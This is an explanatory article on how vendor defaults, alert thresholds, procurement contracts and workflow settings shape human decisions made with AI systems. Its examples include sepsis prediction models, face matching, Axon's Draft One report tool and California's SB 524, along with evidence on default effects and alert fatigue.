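# How defaults, vendor configuration and workflow rules shape human decisions supported by AI systems

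## From a model's output to a person's decision

Hospitals, courts, police forces, immigration agencies, insurers and employers use AI systems to advise people who make decisions about other people. The system estimates something, such as the chance that a patient is developing a dangerous infection or that a defendant will miss a court date, and a doctor or judge decides what to do about it. Many settings outside the model come between the estimate and the decision: the score at which an alert appears, what the screen shows and when, which option is already ticked, what happens if nobody responds, how much time the person has, and how much trouble it is to disagree. These settings, together with the workload and incentives of the staff, make up the decision environment.

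The vendor is the company that supplies the system and first configures it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and the reviewer is the person whose job is to make decisions with its help. A deployer can change the decision environment without changing the model, and the reviewer's decisions may change as a result.

### One patient and one score

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, kills quickly and responds to early treatment, so many hospitals run software that screens for it. Hundreds of US hospitals have a sepsis model from Epic, a company that makes electronic health records. For a woman with pneumonia on a general ward in one of these hospitals, the model computes a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using 66 features of her record. A higher score means a higher risk, but according to *Patient Versus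 Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, an evaluation of the model's second version, the score is not an absolute probability, so a score of 31 does not mean a 31% chance of sepsis.

Her score is a prediction, the model's estimate of a fact or a risk. The vendor sets most of what goes into it, including what the model predicts. Clinicians define sepsis in more than one way, and Epic trained version 2 on the Sepsis-3 definition, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. A hospital can also influence the score by fitting the model to its own patients.

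At 2:15 a.m., the woman's score reaches 31. Whether anyone learns of it depends on the threshold, the score at which the system raises an alert. Epic recommended 25 for a first evaluation of version 2, and each health system then picks its own number. The same score of 31 triggers an alert at a threshold of 25 but not at 35. In the hospital data used for the evaluation, the model ran in "silent" mode. No clinical team saw its scores, so the predictions could not affect anyone's care.

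A threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 inpatient encounters in four US health systems. The probability that the model ranked a random patient with sepsis above one without it ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The study recommends that hospitals validate the model locally and plan for false alarms.

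A recommendation adds a proposed action to an alert, such as drawing blood cultures, calling the physician or starting antibiotics. Clinical leaders at the hospital usually write it as a protocol attached to the alert, though developers sometimes supply the structure. For example, the developers of the pediatric model in *Accurate prediction of sepsis from pediatric emergency department to PICU* set score thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for low, medium and high alerts and gave each level its own response protocol.

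The hospital's own information staff usually then design the screen, using the vendor's software. The fullest account of that work concerns COMPOSER, a deep-learning sepsis model for emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes two to three years of early groundwork, then about six months in which a mixed team surveyed nurses and revised the alert with them, while physicians checked the model's output in a silent trial. The finished alert fired for adults above the threshold, but not for patients who had left the care of the emergency nurses or were receiving comfort care only. It showed the nurse the risk score, the features that contributed most to it and a fixed set of responses. Nurses dismissed only 5.9% of alerts over five months. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the project, attributes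 this largely to the consultation with nurses. That is plausible, but a low dismissal rate does not by itself show that the nurses agreed with the alerts, because the rate could also be low if dismissing an alert took more explaining than accepting it.

If the nurse on the ward is busy and does nothing, the default takes effect. A default is the option already selected, or the result that follows, if the person does not act. The alert might expire, page a physician after ten minutes, or open an order form with antibiotics already ticked. Under a setting called auto-accept, the order would go through without anyone approving it. The hospital chooses the default or keeps the one the vendor shipped. Managers also decide the routing, meaning which cases reach a person, which person, and how many people. Their staffing decisions determine how many other alerts that person faces the same night.

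Finally, the physician looks at the woman and treats her, orders more tests, or overrides the recommendation. The physician controls only this step in the chain, and even here other people have set the time available and the paperwork. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers about AI systems in their jobs and found the same division of control. Clinicians in their sample kept the final say. Bank staff had to explain to customers loan denials issued by underwriting software, and so answered for decisions they had not made. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show why it matters who configured a system as well as who used it.

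### Why a prediction does not settle the recommendation

Suppose the hospital's records show that 12% of patients with scores like this woman's go on to develop sepsis. Should the system recommend a work-up? The 12% cannot answer that without some view of what the two possible mistakes cost. In the simplest case, let M be the harm of missing a patient who has sepsis, F the harm of working up a patient who does not (needless antibiotics, a nurse's time, attention taken from someone else), and p the probability of sepsis. Recommending the work-up has the lower expected cost when

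p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

If a hospital considers a miss nine times as bad as a needless work-up, the cut-off is 1/10, and a patient with a 12% risk gets the recommendation. If another hospital using the same model considers a miss four times as bad, its cut-off is 1/5, and the same patient does not get the recommendation. The hospitals agree on her risk but differ over M and F, which cannot be determined by testing the model's accuracy. The cut-off is a probability, so a hospital cannot apply it directly to Epic's 0-to-100 scale. It first has to find out how often its own patients with a given score had the predicted outcome.

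The economist Alex Albright distinguishes predictions from recommendations in her research on bail. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), she treats a recommendation as a "normative mapping from prediction to action". She arranges decision systems by how much they rely on an algorithm. The person may get no algorithmic information, a prediction alone, or a prediction with a recommendation, and at the far end a rule dictates the outcome. Public debate concentrates on the two ends of this range, while lenders, clinicians and judges often work in the middle.

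Mistakes also have consequences for the reviewer herself, and these need not match the organisation's M and F. A judge's mistake is visible if she releases a defendant who then commits a crime, but not if she holds one who would have turned up for trial. McKay points out that this difference can push people towards the harsher choice. A recommendation may counter that pressure by shifting some of the blame to whoever wrote it, which is how Albright interprets a change in Kentucky judges' bail decisions. So a recommendation can change what a reviewer does even if it contains no new information about the case.

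### Acting on consent and acting unless someone objects

Engineers who studied cockpits and control rooms classified these arrangements well before hospitals used machine learning. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished the kind of work a machine takes over (gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision or carrying it out) from how much of that work it takes over, which they rated on a ten-level scale. A sepsis score automates analysis, a protocol attached to the score automates part of the selection, and auto-accept automates the action.

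The boundary between levels 5 and 6, in the middle of the scale, matters a great deal for defaults. At level 5 the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if a person approves, which human-factors researchers call management by consent. At level 6 it carries out the action unless a person objects in time, which they call management by exception. The proposed action and the person's legal power to stop it can be identical at both levels, but if a distracted reviewer doesn't respond, the action is blocked at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6.

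*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred management by consent, most often because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. These are stated preferences, but the pattern is awkward because time pressure and high workload also make pilots less likely to object in time.

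Consent also has a weakness, because approving a proposal protects against error only if the person can see what the proposal will do. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation carried it out wrongly. The pilots often failed to notice, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the machine's proposed action. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. We can't infer much about nurses today from the failure rates of pilots a quarter of a century ago, but the weakness is general enough to worry about.

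Overreliance means that a reviewer accepts AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means that she rejects output that is right. The distinction goes back to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect "disuse", and listed workload among the factors that affect how well people monitor a machine. Much overreliance comes from a habit called automation bias, which *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* describes as relying on the system's output instead of actively seeking information and assessing the risk.

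Both terms need care when applied to probabilities. If the woman at 12% turns out not to have sepsis, that doesn't make the prediction wrong, since most patients at 12% don't have it. A physician who overrides the recommendation may accept the 12% estimate but weigh the possible harms differently, so not every override is underreliance.

### Why defaults work, and how strongly

Psychologists give three main explanations for why people keep a default. Keeping it takes less effort than changing it. People also read it as an implied recommendation from whoever set it. And it becomes their reference point, so changing it feels like giving something up. All three could apply to an order form with antibiotics already ticked. Unticking the box takes a click and perhaps a reason, the tick can look like hospital policy, and removing the drug can feel like withholding treatment, whereas never adding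 it would not.

Classic studies of defaults found large effects. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an organ-donation experiment in which 82% of participants chose to donate when donating was the default and 42% when it was not. When participants had to choose without a default, 79% donated, so nearly all of the gap came from the default against donating. The same article cites a retirement plan that 86% of new employees joined when enrolment was the default and 50% when it was not, but adds that later research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

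Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. They compared opt-out designs, where the option applies unless the person declines it, with opt-in designs, where the person has to ask for it. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about two thirds of a standard deviation. For yes-or-no choices, the difference was about 27 percentage points. Because the study compared two opposite defaults, it does not measure how far either one moves people from what they would choose with no default. The organ-donation figures show how much this distinction can matter.

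The effects also varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, ten were not significant, and in two the default backfired. Defaults had larger effects in consumer choices than in environmental ones, and larger effects where raters judged that the design implied an endorsement or made the option look like the status quo. Ease of switching explained none of the variation. This is only weak evidence against effort as a cause, because two coders had to judge ease from descriptions of the studies. If the finding is right, making a default easy to leave may not reduce its influence much, because staff will still take it for the organisation's advice.

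Researchers disagree about how far to trust such averages. Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, and this publication bias inflates pooled effects. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for it and found that, if anything, large effects were missing. Filling in the apparent gaps raised their estimate to 0.80, but they warned that one of their checks is unreliable when studies differ as much as these do.

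The argument was about research on nudges in general, which are interventions that steer choices without forbidding any, such as reminders, menu layouts and defaults. A 2022 meta-analysis of 447 nudge effects reported an average of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a correction for that bias and got 0.04. For interventions that alter the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43. They called the evidence for this category undecided, a much milder conclusion than their title.

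Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) objected to averaging at all. In the Data Colada post *Meaningless Means #1*, they argued that neither the average of 0.43 nor its corrected version means anything, because both combine studies as different as moving the vegetarian dishes on a menu and serving people 50% more pasta. They listed defaults among the interventions whose large effects are hard to doubt, and suggested that researchers may skip many default studies because the answer seems obvious, which would bias the literature toward smaller effects. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the corrections assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so an average near zero implies that many nudges backfired and went unpublished. A lopsided distribution, in which most nudges do little and some do a lot, would also fit the published results. The dispute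 continued in May 2026, when Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues published *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, which reached another negative conclusion after correcting for publication bias.

The critics have the stronger case on defaults, since a near-zero average effect across reminders, menus and portion sizes is a poor reason to doubt that a pre-ticked box matters. But the dispute is a reason not to use the 27-point figure to forecast effects in a hospital or a court. Most of this research concerns shoppers, savers or donors choosing for themselves, often once, whereas a nurse or a judge decides about someone else many times a day, with training and a supervisor. They might resist a default better than a shopper does, or, late in a long shift, worse. The only way to find out is to hold the model, the cases and the staff fixed,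 change one setting, and measure how much the decisions change.

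## Buying the system: what the contract and the vendor settle in advance

An organisation can run that kind of experiment only if it can change the setting and has records of what followed, and both depend on what it bought. Before a nurse or a police officer uses the software, the buyer and the vendor have usually settled which settings local staff can change, which the vendor keeps locked, what the system logs, how much notice the vendor gives of updates, and whether the buyer gets a copy to test. If they did not discuss one of these points, the vendor's standard terms and factory settings apply.

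### Procurement as policy

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argued that US agencies make policy when they buy machine-learning systems, but under rules meant for buying goods. Someone has to make value judgments about what the system predicts, whose data it learns from, and how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case. If an agency made these judgments by regulation, administrative law would normally require it to give reasons, draw on expertise and hear from the public. Contracting is largely exempt from those duties. Purchasing rules are meant to secure a good price, competition and fair treatment of bidders, and as a rule only a losing bidder can challenge the outcome. The vendor therefore ends up making policy that the agency may never have deliberated about.

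Amazon sold its face-matching software, Rekognition, with a default confidence threshold of 80%, although its own documentation recommended 99% for many law-enforcement uses. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the default setting to compare members of Congress with a database of arrest photographs. They got 28 false matches, an error rate of about 5%, with African-American and Latino members overrepresented. The test is too old to reveal much about face matching today, but it shows how a vendor's default can become policy. A police force that never discussed the threshold would have left Amazon to decide how much risk of false matches to accept.

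Sometimes a buyer can't find out what policy it has bought. Wisconsin courts used COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending, when sentencing a man named Loomis. He appealed up to the state's supreme court, but no court could establish how the tool used gender. A report to the state had stressed the need to validate COMPAS on Wisconsin's own population, but the state had not done so. Mulligan and Bamberger also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County, could supply the algorithm and substantial detail about its development.

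Mulligan and Bamberger propose that agencies treat a design choice as policy when it limits their later discretion or settles a question of values. They also want systems to show staff the parameters that involve value judgments, so that staff can question and change them, which they call contestable design. Rekognition's threshold would surely count as policy under their test, but most menu options would not, so a city would not have to hold a hearing about each one. A harder problem than the number of hearings is that many purchases have no point at which the agency could deliberate.

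### How AI enters a city government

Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024). Most of the employees worked in technology or innovation departments. Five of the cities could not build AI systems themselves.

For a large purchase, a city publishes a request for proposals, vendors reply, and staff score the replies. In one past purchase that a procurement specialist showed the researchers, ten employees gave each vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan, and the committee then invited its top three for a live demonstration. A city that buys this way can ask about thresholds and logs before it commits.

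These cities acquired much of their AI in other ways. Employees could buy a cheap subscription on a city purchasing card without a solicitation, which meant accepting the vendor's terms of use unchanged. Some tools were free or donated. Departments also "piggybacked" on contracts that other governments had already signed, often without renegotiating them. And vendors added AI features to software the cities were already paying for. In several interviews, employees said they had struggled to switch these features off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker.

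Price is a poor guide to the harm an AI tool can do. A procurement director explained that dollar limits exist to triage risk, with the most expensive projects getting the closest scrutiny, which makes sense for school buses and pencils. But no spending limit would have caught the free transcription tool that one city employee used, which could have passed residents' information to its vendor. That city's technology department often learned of small purchases only after the fact, whereas another city in the study sent even donated software through central review.

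Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI outside the formal process. Nineteen interviews can't establish that this is true of most AI, especially since, as the researchers acknowledge, they found participants through personal contacts and covered mainly large cities. They also interviewed no vendors. Their account of the routes by which cities acquire AI is better supported, because they checked it against the cities' own procurement handbooks.

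Cities that bought a system formally had to sign a contract before they could get past the vendor's paywall and use it, so they agreed to terms before they could see how the defaults behaved. Three employees regretted how they had negotiated a contract once harms appeared. One city found that its contract entitled it to five support calls. Vendors often refused to give accuracy figures for different demographic groups, citing intellectual property. When they did supply figures, staff could not always use them. One privacy manager asked how her department was supposed to know whether a reported value was good.

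Whether a city's reviewers could block a purchase also mattered. One director rejected a vendor that called basic performance information proprietary, and she could do so because city policy required purchases to pass her AI review. In other cities the reviewers had no such power, and purchases went ahead although the vendors had not met the cities' standards.

### When the vendor's training limits the advice

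Some of what a buyer acquires does not appear in the system's settings. Organisations increasingly ask general-purpose language models to recommend a course of action. After a model's initial training on text, its vendor trains it further towards aims such as safety and honesty, a process called alignment. The customer can write instructions, called prompts, but cannot undo the training. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) tested how far prompts can change a model's recommendation.

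Park, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, wrote 20 business dilemmas with two options each. Option B fitted the vendors' published aims, and option A served a business goal but partly compromised those aims. In one dilemma, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing and monitor it (A) or halt production to find the source (B). Park gave the models each dilemma in neutral wording and then with added pressure from duties to shareholders, a financial crisis or competition. Park collected 50 answers for each version and counted a reversal when a model that had favoured B under the neutral wording mostly chose A under pressure.

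| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured B at the start | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The two versions of Llama, Meta's openly released model, are the most informative comparison because they share an architecture and differ only in the further training Meta did after the initial training. With that training, the model usually started from B and was much harder to move away from it. How much the commercial models differed depended on the subject. GPT reversed in 78% of the tests on harm to third parties and Claude in 11%, but neither reversed in any test on physical safety or honesty. Customers who give the same instructions to different vendors' models could therefore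 get different advice.

Park also offers a way to estimate beforehand how hard a reversal will be. If p is the share of neutral answers that favour B, the distance from p to an even split, measured by a standard statistic called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

−½ ln[4p(1 − p)].

This comes to 0.51 when p is 90%, 1.61 when it is 99% and 2.76 when it is 99.9%. A recommendation can reverse only if the vendor's training leaves room for a shift at least that large. Nobody outside the company can observe how much room there is, so outsiders can't tell from the formula whether a reversal is possible. The aligned Llama did reverse less often in dilemmas that required a larger shift, but that comparison rests on 19 dilemmas, and a model near an even split would be expected to reverse more easily.

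The experiment is too limited to support Park's conclusion that better prompting cannot solve the problem. Park kept the prompts simple to reveal default behaviour, and did not try the long instructions, company policies and retrieved documents that a serious deployer would supply. The commercial models were among their vendors' smaller ones, and Park had no unaligned versions to compare them with. Google's Gemini refused to answer so many of the dilemmas that Park dropped it from the main analysis.

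All the pressure also pushed towards the option that was less safe, less honest or less fair. When a model keeps recommending that a food plant stop production despite a reminder about shareholders, its vendor may have constrained it, or it may simply be giving good advice. Many buyers would pay for that rigidity. A second experiment avoids this problem because its task had no obviously better answer. Park asked both versions of Llama to rank five groups by priority in eight business decisions. The unaligned version put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and the aligned version in 28%, while the share of rankings that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%. The aligned version weighted the five groups almost as unevenly as the unaligned one (0.300 against 0.316 on Park's measure, where zero means equal weight). A firm using either version would get priorities that it had not chosen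 and probably didn't know about.

Buyers should therefore test the model on their own dilemmas before signing and again after every update, as Park also recommends. Such testing costs little and catches changes that a benchmark of the model's general ability would miss.

### Draft One and the missing first draft

Axon, which sells body cameras and Tasers to police forces, also sells Draft One, a tool that uses a language model to draft police reports from body-camera audio. Prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges rely on those reports. Draft One shows how much a vendor can leave for the buyer to configure, and how much it can settle itself by deciding what to record.

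According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the software can produce a draft five minutes after the officer stops recording. The officer picks the footage, gives the type of incident and the seriousness of the charge, chooses a length, and can type or dictate extra details. The draft contains bracketed gaps for things nobody said aloud, and the officer cannot submit the report until they are gone. Before submitting, the officer signs a statement that he or she has reviewed the draft in detail.

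Other safeguards depend on the agency. It can have Draft One insert obvious errors into the text, which officers must catch before they can copy or submit the report. It can require a minimum amount of editing or only recommend one. It can reword the statement that officers sign. It can also restrict the tool by incident type or charge level, as Axon notes in its product card. Two police forces with the same language model might therefore produce reports that deserve different levels of trust. One might limit Draft One to minor incidents and make officers find planted errors, while the other requires only a signature.

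The ACLU (2024) reported that Axon's chief executive conceded that agencies' feedback on the planted errors had generally been poor. The safeguard takes time and annoys officers who have several reports to finish, while the benefit goes largely to people whom an unnoticed mistake might have harmed. Agencies with the busiest staff are likely to leave an optional safeguard of this kind turned off.

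In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One kept no version of a draft after the officer had pasted the text into the report and closed the window, so there was no way to tell which sentences the officer had written and which the software had written. EFF also found no way for an agency to export a list of the officers who had used the tool, so an auditor had to go through the logs one officer or one report at a time.

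A minor setting determined whether an agency could count its AI-drafted reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure sentence at the bottom of each one, so its staff could search for the words "Draft One", and they found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, did not require the sentence and told EFF that they could not produce a list. When the police department in Frederick, Colorado, struggled with a similar request, an Axon representative explained that the company tracked Draft One reports internally and exported the data for the department.

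Axon has given two reasons for not keeping drafts. A product manager said at a public discussion that the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices. According to the user guide, the design avoids storing reports outside the agency's own records system. Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report typed by hand. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a typed one, has two authors, so the version Axon supplies and the version the officer signs should count as separate records.

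EFF campaigns against this use of AI, and its claim that Axon set out to prevent audits is an interpretation. The missing drafts require little interpretation, though, because an Axon employee said the omission was deliberate and explained its purpose. EFF also has the stronger case in the word-processor argument, because if officers are supposed to correct the AI's mistakes, a supervisor needs the uncorrected text to check whether they do.

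### What California changed

California took the decision away from both Axon and its customers. The governor signed SB 524 in October 2025, and it became chapter 587 of that year's statutes, according to CalMatters' *SB 524* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a news report carried by Caribbean Focus. Police agencies must have a policy requiring every page of an AI-drafted report to name the program and disclose that AI wrote all or part of the report, according to LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025). The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report. It must also keep an audit trail of who used the AI and which recordings the AI drew on. The law also limits what the vendor may do with an agency's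 data, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory.

EFF saw three ways for California's police to comply. Axon could change the product, officers could save each draft themselves, or agencies could stop using Draft One. Axon does seem to have changed the product. Its May 2026 guide lists a usage report for Draft One and a retention report for original AI-generated drafts, so EFF's 2025 findings may no longer describe what an agency can get. In the same guide, Axon still warns officers who work in Axon Evidence, its evidence-storage system, that they will lose the draft they are revising if they close the browser tab. An agency outside California should therefore ask which drafts its own setup keeps.

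With a retained first draft, a defence lawyer can compare the machine's text with the officer's, and a supervisor can measure how much officers edit. The law defines the first draft as the initial narrative "produced solely by AI", in the words of the California Legislature's bill analysis. But Draft One now invites officers to type or dictate details before it generates the narrative, and it includes those details in the text. Axon does not store them, although the audit trail shows that the officer supplied some. A reader of the saved draft could not tell from the text alone whether a threatening gesture came from the recording or from the officer's memory. An officer can also discard one draft and generate another, so the first draft may not be the one the report was based on.

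### Do buying rules cover configuration?

SB 524 regulates a particular product setting, while most guidance for public buyers is broader. The GovAI Coalition, a network of US local governments, publishes a fact sheet for vendors to complete and contract terms that buyers can attach to an agreement. As Johnson and colleagues describe them, the fact sheet covers training data, test conditions, performance and fairness, so it mostly concerns the model. The contract terms deal more with daily use and require vendors to plan for incidents, fix them, and give the government a way to monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities Johnson and colleagues studied planned to select the items they cared about. Neither document helps with a tool that an employee bought with a purchasing card.

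Three more general instruments date from 2025 in their current or best-known form. In Memorandum M-25-22, the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to cover data use, intellectual property, dependence on one vendor, and advance notice of new AI features in their AI contracts. The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI have a version for high-risk systems that follows the EU's AI Act, so it includes logging, instructions for use, and an interface for human oversight. IEEE 3119, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers the buying process from defining the problem to monitoring the contract.

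All three cover more than the model, and the EU clauses come closest to covering configuration because they concern what the reviewer can see and do. But a buyer could have a good interface for oversight without an agreement about who may change the threshold behind it. A vendor that gives notice of a new feature may not mention that an old feature has a new default. And even a sound buying process will leave settings out of the contract unless someone involved thinks to ask about them.

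### What to get in writing

The contract, or an attachment to it, should therefore deal with configuration directly. On the evidence above, a buyer needs at least the following:

- An inventory of the settings that affect which cases reach a person, what that person sees and what happens if nobody acts. It should give each setting's value at delivery, who may change it, and the vendor's advice for this particular use. A police force buying Rekognition on those terms would have seen 80% and 99% side by side.
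- Logs that preserve the system's original output, the reviewer's changes and the settings in force at the time. The buyer should be able to export them in bulk without asking the vendor.
- Notice before an update changes the model, a threshold or a default, with time to test it and a right to postpone it or to refuse a new feature.
- A test copy, ideally before signing, on which the buyer can run its own past cases under different settings.
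- The information needed to evaluate the system after purchase, including error rates for different groups, and a right to leave if the vendor withholds it.

Small customers may not get all of this. Employees repeatedly told Johnson and colleagues that they felt they had no leverage over vendors, and a city that buys a $20 subscription has none. The city can still require its staff to get approval before they use any AI tool, whatever the price.

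A buyer should not want control of every setting. Locked settings can improve security. Axon (2026) announced in its release notes for early 2026 that the last agencies requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in only from certain administrators would have to require it from everyone, with no way to switch back. It is hard to see what legitimate local preference this overrode. Locked settings also help with validation and support. If a vendor has tested a medical model with one threshold and one alert screen, it can vouch for that arrangement, but a hospital that changes both may be using a combination nobody has tested. Support staff can also diagnose faults more easily when customers run similar configurations. Finally, a locked setting can protect the public by preventing the buyer from removing a safeguard. If Axon had made planted errors compulsory in Draft One, an agency could not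 have switched them off for being unpopular.

The same release notes describe a more difficult case, a model added to Axon's vehicle-mounted plate readers that identifies which state issued a licence plate. When it is confident enough, it suppresses alerts that appear to match a plate from the wrong state. Axon turned the model on by default. An agency may turn it off only after consulting Axon's support staff, and doing so turns it off on every vehicle with that system. Fewer false alerts should mean fewer drivers stopped by mistake, but if the model misreads the state, officers may never see a genuine match. Axon is better placed to measure how often each happens. But the agency has to answer for the mistaken stops and the missed cars, so it has a strong claim to see those error rates and to help set the confidence threshold.

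## Setting thresholds and routing cases: who and what reaches a person

A threshold trades one kind of error for another, whether it governs plate readers, sepsis alerts or face matches. If a hospital lowers it, the system catches more ill patients and raises more false alarms. If the hospital raises it, the false alarms fall and more ill patients go unnoticed. To judge a setting, a hospital counts the ill patients who trigger an alert (true positives, TP), the ill patients who don't (false negatives, FN), the healthy patients who trigger one (false positives, FP) and the healthy patients who don't (true negatives, TN). Three rates follow:

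- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of ill patients who trigger an alert.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of healthy patients who do not.
- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that are right.

The last rate also depends on how common the illness is. If π is the share of patients who are ill,

positive predictive value = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

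A model can keep the same sensitivity and specificity and still produce mostly false alarms on a ward where the illness is rare. Nurses notice positive predictive value most, because they see the alerts and not the patients who never triggered one.

### Two settings for the same model

Take an invented hospital with 10,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill. Its managers can choose between two thresholds for the same model.

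| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| True alerts | 160 | 120 |
| False alerts | 980 | 294 |
| All alerts | 1,140 | 414 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 29% |
| Share of true alerts that staff act on (assumed) | 40% | 70% |
| Ill patients treated after an alert | 64 | 84 |

Setting A catches 40 more ill patients than setting B, but 20 fewer get treated because staff ignore more of its alerts. This result depends on the two response rates, which are assumptions. If staff acted on 40% of true alerts under both settings, A would lead to 64 treatments and B to 48. B leads to more treatments only if its response rate is more than one and a third times A's (80/60). If A's rate is 40%, B's would have to exceed about 53%.

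Limited staff time alone can produce a gap of that size, even if nobody grows weary or cynical. Suppose the staff have time to investigate 400 alerts and pick them at random. Under A, they investigate 35% of the alerts and reach 56 ill patients. Under B, they investigate 97% and reach 116. A hospital that sets its cut-off at F/(F + M), based only on the harms of the two mistakes, assumes that somebody acts on every alert. That may be false when the number of staff is fixed.

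### What is known about alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency of staff to respond less to alerts as they receive more of them. Evidence for it predates hospital AI. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians who received simple rule-based reminders and drug warnings. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in a visit. Repeated reminders about the same patient lowered acceptance further. The study found no effect of general workload, and no decline over time in responses to a newly introduced alert.

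That supports the direction of the assumption in the table but not its size. It also suggests that a hospital might improve the response to setting A by suppressing repeat alerts, without losing any sensitivity.

There is little direct evidence on AI systems. Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, reviewed 11 studies that compared such systems with usual care or older software. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the output, overrode it or relied on it. Every experimental study had a high risk of bias, and the risk was even higher in the others.

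A hospital trial in Taiwan shows why a raw response rate can mislead. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) randomised 13,631 inpatients who were not under a cardiologist's care. A model read their electrocardiograms for signs of low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. When a patient in the intervention group scored above the threshold, the doctor got an on-screen alert. The model also scored the control group, but nobody saw those results.

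Doctors ordered a heart ultrasound for 231 of the 629 patients with alerts (37%), close to the 40% assumed for setting A. They also ordered one for 248 of the 583 control patients (43%) whom the model had flagged without alerting their doctors. The alerts therefore did not lead to more scans, but they seem to have led to better-chosen ones, since 79 of the 231 scans found the condition, against 50 of the 248. Deaths within 30 days did not differ between the groups. In the invented hospital, too, some of the 64 or 84 patients would have received treatment without an alert, and the hospital could learn how many only with a comparison group.

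The Taiwanese figures also show how any hospital can use its alert count to check the specificity a vendor or developer reports, before it knows any diagnoses. In earlier validation, the threshold had a specificity of 89.1%, so it should flag at least 10.9% of patients, even on a ward where nobody is ill. In the trial it flagged about 9%. The specificity on these wards must therefore have been higher than in the validation data, which meant a lower rate of false alarms.

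### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known warning about thresholds comes from the first version of Epic's sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended at the time, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases (sensitivity 33%, specificity 83%). About 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one case. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. Tuning the threshold could have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but it would not have made the model better at ranking patients by risk. The model scored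 a random patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time.

Even a well-chosen threshold can stop working well when the patients change. In a separate study of 24 US hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, although the threshold had stayed the same and the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The new patients were sicker in ways that resembled sepsis. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020.

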